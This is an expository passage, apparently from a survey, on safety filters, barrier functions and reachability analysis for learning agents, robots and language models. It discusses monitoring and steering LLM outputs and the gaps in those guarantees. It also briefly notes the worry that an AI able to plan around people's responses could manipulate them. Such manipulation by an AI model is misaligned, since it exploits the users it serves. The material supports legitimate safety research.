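Rewarding the agent for obeying the rules hardly reduced violations. The checks eliminated them, but lowered arrivals by about four percentage points if the agent also trained with them. Adding the checks only after training nearly halved arrivals, probably because they forced the agent into situations it had rarely met. On 49 encounters recorded off the US coast, which were less critical, adding the checks after training lowered arrivals only from 84.7% to 82.4%.

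The proof that the agent obeys the rules covers every trajectory, but only with two ships, because with three the regulations can require a ship to hold its course for one and turn for another. The proof also doesn't cover whether the emergency manoeuvre works, since the regulations don't define precisely what minimising the risk of collision means. The agent had no collisions in tests, but the proof doesn't rule them out. Krasowski and Althoff also had to tune the time limits by hand so that the rules could be satisfied, and they haven't proved that this is always possible.

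*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues, 2025) uses the rules to find better training examples. An optimiser steers the other ship so that the agent breaks a rule, while the other ship obeys its own. The optimiser first brings about an encounter, then tries to make the agent respond wrongly. A simple search for low scores could keep producing runs in which the ships never meet and the agent obeys the rule automatically. The violations the optimiser finds become new training scenarios. Agents trained this way obeyed the rules more consistently, but a search that finds no violation doesn't prove that none exists.

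### Barriers for a series of deadlines

Barrier functions can also enforce formulas of signal temporal logic while an agent trains. Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026), in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, do this for tasks with time windows and moving targets. The agent knows each target's position and top speed but not where it will go next. An algorithm first finds an order in which the agent can visit all the targets in time. Each task i in this order then gets a barrier:

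b_i = time left for task i − ( worst-case distance through all targets up to i ) / ( agent's top speed − strongest disturbance )

The barrier function is the time the agent has to spare if every target moves in the way that is worst for the agent. The filter acts on the task with the least time to spare and changes the agent's action only as much as necessary.

Suppose a drone with a top speed of 2 m/s flies in wind of up to 0.5 m/s, so it can always make at least 1.5 m/s. It must reach a charger within 30 seconds and then a fixed inspection site within 32 seconds of the start. The charger is 20 m away and can move at 0.2 m/s, so the drone may have to fly up to 26 m to reach it. This takes 17.3 seconds at 1.5 m/s, which leaves 12.7 seconds to spare. The site is 12 m from the charger, or 18 m if the charger moves away from it for 30 seconds. Both legs together then take 29.3 seconds, which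 leaves only 2.7 seconds to spare. A filter that considered only the charger would let the drone wait up to 12.7 seconds, too long to guarantee that it reaches the site on time.

If no action satisfies the barrier condition, the program allows a shortfall δ and penalises it. With the linear choice of α, the barrier never falls below −δ/γ, so the agent can be at most δ/γ time steps late. For example, if δ = 1 and γ = 0.5, it can be at most two steps late. But the solver chooses δ as the agent moves, and the theorem doesn't limit δ in advance.

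In the first of two simulations, the agent had to visit one of two moving chargers in every window of 90 steps, and it did so in 99.56% of training episodes. In the second, it had to visit two randomly moving targets in set time windows, stay at each for ten steps, and recharge at least every 110 steps. It did this 95.2% of the time, and most failures were short delays. Agents without these tasks earned more reward because they never had to leave the high-reward area to recharge.

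A method based on barrier functions can enforce nested requirements such as "always recharge within 90 steps" from the first training episode. The time windows matter because they turn the formula into a finite list of deadlines. The method also assumes that the agent can change its velocity instantly. A machine with momentum, like the cart, would need a different formula for the travel time, which Yüksel and colleagues leave to future work.

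### Turning violations into penalties

Penalties are much easier to apply, because they require neither a model nor a safe controller. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add them to proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They translate each rule into an automaton that runs alongside the agent and issues a cost whenever the agent breaks the rule. Training subtracts the costs from the reward with a weight λ, which changes after each update:

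λ ← max{ 0, λ + step size × ( average cost − limit ) }

The weight rises when the average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Zhang and colleagues prove that training settles near a point where small changes to the agent no longer improve this trade-off. They don't prove that the agent obeys the rules there, or even that it keeps the average cost within the limit.

They tested the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with three training runs per agent:

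| Training | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.262 | 1.3% |
| Penalties with a strict limit | 0.143 | 7.7% |
| Penalties with a looser limit | 0.170 | 23.6% |
| Penalties without the collision rule | 0.159 | 0.9% |

The strict version's collision rate was 45% lower than ordinary PPO's, but this is weak evidence. Its collision count was higher, at 154.3 against 8.0. The ranges across training runs overlap, and no agent completed even a quarter of the route on average. The collision rate was almost as low without the collision rule, so it is hard to credit that rule with the improvement. The strict version also seems to have exceeded its limit, with an average cost of 0.25 against a limit of 0.02. In a second environment, where a robot crosses coloured zones, the penalised agents hit walls slightly more often than ordinary PPO did.

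The penalty can also go directly into the training of a neural network that learns from recorded trajectories. Ansarifard, Mancanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies*, train transformers, the type of network behind large language models, to generate trajectories one piece at a time. During training, they estimate the probability P that a generated trajectory satisfies the formula. They then minimise

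α × ( −log P ) + (1 − α) × ( error in predicting the recorded data )

Unlike a shield, this method accepts any formula about finite trajectories. However, its two test formulas were both in the reach-avoid class. One required the agent to avoid bombs on a grid, and the other required it to reach a goal while avoiding them.

For one type of transformer, the share of trajectories that satisfied each formula rose from 0% to 100% with α = 0.8, but did not improve with α at 0.4 or below. With α = 0.6, the agent avoided the bombs but never reached the goal. For another type, the best setting raised the share only from 35.3% to 49.9% for the avoid formula, and from 1.8% to 4.7% for reach-avoid. Because the benefit varies so much, a designer has to test the result.

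### How the guarantees compare

| Method | What the proof covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Verified manoeuvres | every trajectory | two ships, accurate models, and an acceptable action always available |
| Barriers for deadlines | every trajectory, with possible delays that depend on the shortfall | instant changes of velocity, known limits on wind and target speeds |
| Sampled runs | a chosen share of trajectories, with a chosen confidence | same conditions in use as in the test |
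| Penalties | nothing about obeying the rule | none beyond a way to detect violations |

Similar percentages can mean different things in these studies. The 95% for the evasion rule is a lower bound. The 95.2% for the drone-like agent with moving targets is a measured average over training, and most of the agent's failures were small delays. Neither number would be acceptable for a rule whose violation could kill someone.

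Researchers can add a sampling guarantee to an agent however they trained it, because the bound uses only the scores of its runs. An agent trained with penalties could therefore get the same kind of guarantee as the robot in the 2023 study. The test has to come after training, because further learning changes the agent's behaviour. It also must not be used to search for an agent that passes. An agent that breaks the rule in 5% of runs has a 7.7% chance of passing a 50-run test, so if a designer trains and tests ten such agents, the chance that at least one passes is about 55%. The repeated tests that widen the noise band have the same problem, which is another reason to test the finished agent with new runs.

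## Hazards that are hard to write as a set of states

Suppose a household robot must lift an open bag of sweets without spilling any. "Never spill" is an avoid requirement with the same form as "never hit the wall", and it needs no memory, probabilities or comparison between trajectories. But the designer has to specify the failure set, and no simple condition like p > 10 covers every arrangement of the soft bag and its loose contents that counts as a spill.

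The 2023 claim concerns the form of a requirement. Adding memory or linking several tasks can change the form, but neither helps a designer who can't say which states are bad. Sometimes the answer depends on the owner, who may or may not mind a robot driving over the rug. Sometimes the robot can't measure the relevant state, such as the temperature of a pan that it sees only through an ordinary camera. A harmful turn in a conversation can involve both problems, and no known equations describe how a conversation develops.

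### Learning the failure set from examples

Inverse constraint learning infers the rules from what experts avoid. It assumes that the expert earns as much reward as the rules allow, so if a faster route exists and the expert never takes it, something on that route must be forbidden. The inference fails if the expert overlooked the route.

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, learn the failure set from labelled images instead, so they don't need an expert. Their method has four steps:

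1. Record camera images and actions from many runs, including some that go wrong, and train a world model on them. This is a neural network that compresses each observation into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change it.
2. Label the images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ that is negative for failures. The failure set contains every latent state z with ℓ(z) < 0.
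3. Compute the avoid value inside the world model, with ℓ in place of the clearance and without further trials on the robot.
4. Let the agent act if the predicted next state has a value above a small threshold, and otherwise use the safest known action.

In one simulation, a robot had to pull out a block from between two others without knocking them over. In one failed run, the classifier reported a failure at step 28, after the blocks had fallen, but the value was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 runs, the filter reduced failures from 36% to 20% and raised successes from 64% to 80%.

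Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,300 runs of a real robot arm with a bag of Skittles, including 150 demonstrations of spills. They then tested the filter on an agent that had learned to lift the bag by the wrong end. The agent spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and only one sweet fell out in three of those four. The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer and probably move in ways the world model had not learned.

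### What learning does to the proof

The usual proof still holds if the failure set, the dynamics and the value function are exact. Here all three are learned, so the filter protects against failure only as the world model and classifier represent it. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their practical method has no formal guarantee.

A filter that works from images can perform almost as well as one that receives the true state when the training data cover the situation well. For a simulated car with known dynamics, the image-based filter avoided the obstacle from 240 of the 250 starting states in which this was possible, compared with 246 for a learned filter that received the true state. When the training data contained no right turns, the image-based filter wrongly labelled states unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. That error is cautious, but errors in a world model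 can also lead a filter to label unsafe states safe.

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example in which the training data contain no examples of a car entering a forbidden region. When the world model simulates a path into the region, the simulated car jumps to a safe place outside it, so a filter that relies on this prediction does not detect the danger.

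Their remedy also augments the state. They train several networks to predict the next latent state, measure how much the predictions disagree, and add this uncertainty to the state. The failure set then also includes every state whose uncertainty is above a threshold. In 1,000 simulated runs of a similar block task, failures fell from 41% without a filter to 30% with the earlier latent filter and 20% with the new one. The new filter intervened about 38% of the time, up from 7% for the earlier one, and the share of runs that timed out rose from 1% to 8%.

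Seo and colleagues set the threshold by conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses held-out data to limit how often a certain kind of error occurs. The resulting guarantee limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, but not how often it misses a hazard, since all the networks may make the same wrong prediction.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter while the robot is running. The method compares predicted latent states with those inferred from later observations, and uses the errors to build a set of plausible latent states. The filter then acts on the lowest value of any state in this set. This makes it more cautious when the world model has recently been wrong, but it can respond only to errors that have already appeared.

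### Hazards missing from the latent state

Even an accurate classifier can't use information that the robot's sensors don't provide. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the filter had to lift the pan before the wax exceeded 72°C. With only an ordinary camera, the filter failed in 17 of 20 trials. With an infrared camera as well, it succeeded every time.

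Overall accuracy partly hid the problem because most of the recorded moments were safe, so a classifier could score well by nearly always answering "safe". A simple classifier was right 87% of the time with ordinary camera images and 97% with infrared. But the ordinary images removed only about 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax was too hot, while infrared removed 80%.

In a second task, the robot tilted an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill after it happened, but not whether the bottle was full beforehand. In 50 trials with a full bottle, the camera-only model gave a spill probability below 20% for more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with a touch sensor made this mistake only once.

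Kim and colleagues found two partial remedies. For the wax, they trained the world model with infrared images so that it learned to infer temperature, even though the robot later had only an ordinary camera. For the rice, they adjusted how cautious the filter was to match how accurately the world model predicted failures. Both remedies made the robot safer but more conservative.

The latent state can also leave out information that the camera captured. Suppose a filter receives the cart's position but not its speed. At p = 6, coasting is safe at 2 m/s, but at 4 m/s it makes a crash unavoidable. The filter has to treat both cases alike, so it must either block a safe action at 2 m/s or allow an unsafe one at 4 m/s.

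*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) measures this effect by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. To stop every recorded hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse every cell that contains one. The share of safe actions that fall in those cells is therefore the minimum share that such a filter must refuse.

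They tested three designs on a simulated ball that had to reach a goal in a maze without touching the walls or a block. The filters they ran used trained classifiers instead of making one decision per cell. They set each classifier's threshold so that it would accept a new hazard with a probability of at most 2%:

| Latent state used by the filter | Minimum refusals with one decision per cell | Safe actions refused | All hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted |
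|---|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's, trained without safety labels | 96–97% | 30.2% | 1.8% | 15.3% |
| The planner's, trained with safety labels | 94–96% | 31.8% | 2.1% | 11.6% |
| From a separate network trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |

The last two columns show why a guarantee about the average hazard can mislead. All three filters accepted about 2% of hazards overall, but the first accepted 15.3% of those caused by the block. The block was visible in the images but missing from the planner's latent state. When Mootz and colleagues moved the block so that a safe action became dangerous, the first filter's decision stayed the same in all 600 test pairs.

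With the separate network, the ball reached 72% of reachable goals, compared with 39% and 32% for the other two. The statistical guarantee covers random actions like those in the recorded data, but not the actions of a planner, which may favour unusual situations. The results come from a single environment.

### Constraints given in words

A person may know which places a robot should avoid without being able to write them as a failure set. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that lets the person describe the hazard in words, for example "Avoid the area surrounded by caution tape". A vision-language model, which connects text with images, draws a box around the matching object in the camera image. The robot uses a depth camera to locate the box on the floor and adds that area to its failure set.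 It then updates the avoid value, starting from the old one because most of the values won't change much.

The system uses a known model of a wheeled robot with bounded disturbances, so the reachability proof still applies to whatever failure set it infers, but that set may not match what the person meant. In a simulated home gym, the phrase "floor mat and weights" produced an area 0.83 times the correct size, while "exercise station" produced one 4.04 times too large. A set that is too large blocks useful routes, and one that is too small leaves part of the area unprotected.

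In two simulated rooms, only the robot with the language-based filter avoided both the physical obstacles and the areas the person had named. A planner that received the same information but had no filter failed in both rooms. On a real robot, the filtered system went around the caution tape and reached its goal in about 26 seconds. A planner without the spoken instruction took about 18 seconds because it drove through the taped area.

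A new instruction can also arrive too late. At p = 6 and v = 3, the cart can stop before the wall. If someone forbids everything past p = 8, the cart has 2 m left but needs 2.25 m to stop. Its current state is in the old safe set, which was control invariant, but not in the new one. In one simulation by Santos and colleagues, the update took three seconds. The robot avoided the forbidden area when the instruction came after 6 or 9 seconds, but not after 12.

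*AnySafe* (2025) lets the user specify the failure with an example image instead of words. The failure set contains latent states whose similarity to the image exceeds a calibrated threshold. Training uses many possible images, so the robot doesn't have to compute a new value function for each request. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) combines latent safety filters with constraints given in language.

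### Conversation as a safety game

*Human-AI Safety*, by Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, proposes applying the same mathematics to conversations between people and AI systems. In its example, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn, and the chatbot says to put the kernels in a bowl and then microwave the bowl. If the bowl is metal, the first instruction has led to a dangerous situation, although nothing was wrong when the chatbot gave it. A safety filter would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

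The complete state of this game includes the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI's internal representation of the interaction. The AI has access only to its own representation, z, so the filter must use that. The AI's actions are what it writes or does. The person's actions play the same role as the wind does for the cart, so the avoid value is calculated for the worst response within a predicted range.

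The failure set covers violations of a person's critical needs, such as physical safety or financial security. Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish these from values and preferences, which belong in the objective the AI tries to maximise. Designers could specify some needs as general rules and obtain others from common sense, direct feedback or observing a particular user.

The theorem guarantees that the AI never enters the failure set it infers, provided that the filter starts in a state from which its fallback policy can maintain safety and the person behaves within the predicted range. But the inferred set may leave out real harms, since a chatbot may not notice that a remark has hurt someone. A system that never recognised any harm would satisfy the theorem and could still hurt its users.

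The range of human behaviour the filter should account for is just as hard to choose. If it includes everything a person could do, almost any advice might lead to harm, so the filter would block nearly everything. If it is too narrow, a real user may act outside it, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to predict plausible responses. They expect such systems to have only statistical guarantees for the foreseeable future, which leave room for rare catastrophes. They also warn that an AI able to plan around people's responses could use that ability to manipulate them.

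### Steering a language model's text

*Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability* (Karnik and Bansal, 2025) applies reachability analysis to text generation. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is a list of numbers from an inner layer of the model, computed for the latest token. The action is a small change to those numbers, and the dynamics are the model's process for choosing the next token.

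The failure set contains any text that an offensive-language classifier rates as at least 50% likely to be offensive. A neural network learns to predict the lowest margin that the rest of the response will reach. The filter intervenes only when the predicted margin is at or below a chosen threshold. It then samples small changes to the state and applies the one with the highest predicted margin.

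In tests on five open models, the method detected unsafe responses earlier and more accurately than previous methods, and steering substantially reduced them. But the classifier that defined the failure set also judged the steered responses. The tests therefore show that the filter can steer a model toward responses that the classifier rates as safe, but they are weaker evidence that those responses are harmless.

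The choice of state also weakens the connection to the proof. The next token depends on stored information about all earlier tokens, which grows with the text, but Karnik and Bansal keep only the numbers for the latest token to make the problem manageable. Two conversations could have the same numbers and still continue differently. The classifier also processes the entire response so far, so its output may depend on words that the reduced state leaves out.

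The value function predicts what will happen without steering. A negative value means that the model is heading for an offensive response, but it doesn't show whether steering could prevent this. In ordinary reachability analysis, the value accounts for the best available actions. The method also assumes that the model always picks its most likely next token, whereas many applications choose tokens partly at random.

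Barrier functions depend on the classifier in the same way. *BarrierSteer* (2026) uses classifiers of a model's internal state as barrier functions and combines several of them to cover different constraints. Its guarantees hold only if the learned barriers capture the intended safety property. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) proves that its filter keeps a positive distance from the boundary of a classifier's toxic region, given a suitable starting state and conditions on the model and classifier, and illustrates this on a small transformer. The extra distance protects against small modelling errors, but it doesn't help if the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place.

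The survey *When control meets large language models* (2026) lists formal guarantees for such controllers as an open problem. It also calls for extending reachability-based steering to several kinds of harm.

### Defining failure by outcomes

For an agent that can act, the designer can define failure by what happens in the world instead of by the agent's text. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for language models that drive cars, shop online or advise human drivers. If a shopping agent must leave its user enough money for a month's living costs, the margin is the bank balance minus those costs. The states where this margin is negative form an ordinary failure set, even though the agent receives and produces only text.

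The filter's state is an encoding of recent observations and actions, so it already contains some memory. Reinforcement learning estimates the avoid value and trains a fallback policy that can generate a replacement action. A replacement matters because refusing to act, the usual response to an unsafe request, doesn't stop a moving car.

| Role | Conversation game | Text steering | Outcome-based filter |
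|---|---|---|---|
| State | the AI's representation of the interaction | numbers from an inner layer for the latest token | an encoding of recent observations and actions |
| Action | the AI's next output | a small change to those numbers | a text command or advice |
| Dynamics | how the person and the world respond | how the model chooses the next token | how the world responds |
| Failure set | inferred violations of critical needs | text that a classifier rates as offensive | outcomes such as a collision or bankruptcy |

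In three simulated settings, Pandya and colleagues found that their filters predicted unsafe outcomes more reliably than filters trained on text labels or immediate outcomes, without reducing task performance. Measuring outcomes avoids the circularity of using the same text classifier both to define safety and to judge it. But it requires a simulator in which the agent can crash or go bankrupt during training, which is much harder to build for psychological harm.

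Their recursion averages the value over possible next observations, so a positive value doesn't rule out failure. Suppose a purchase leaves the user $400 above the limit nine times in ten and $1,000 below it otherwise. The average margin is $260, even though one purchase in ten ends in failure. The learned value and fallback policy add further errors, as in the robot experiments.

A safety proof is easier to preserve when a language model controls a machine whose dangers are physical. In *Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (2025), GPT-4o steers a small wheeled robot with up to 1.5 commands per second, while a reachability filter checks the robot's possible motion over several time steps. Keeping the robot away from obstacles is an ordinary avoid requirement on positions, so the filter needs a reliable model of the robot's motion but not of how GPT-4o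 chooses its commands.
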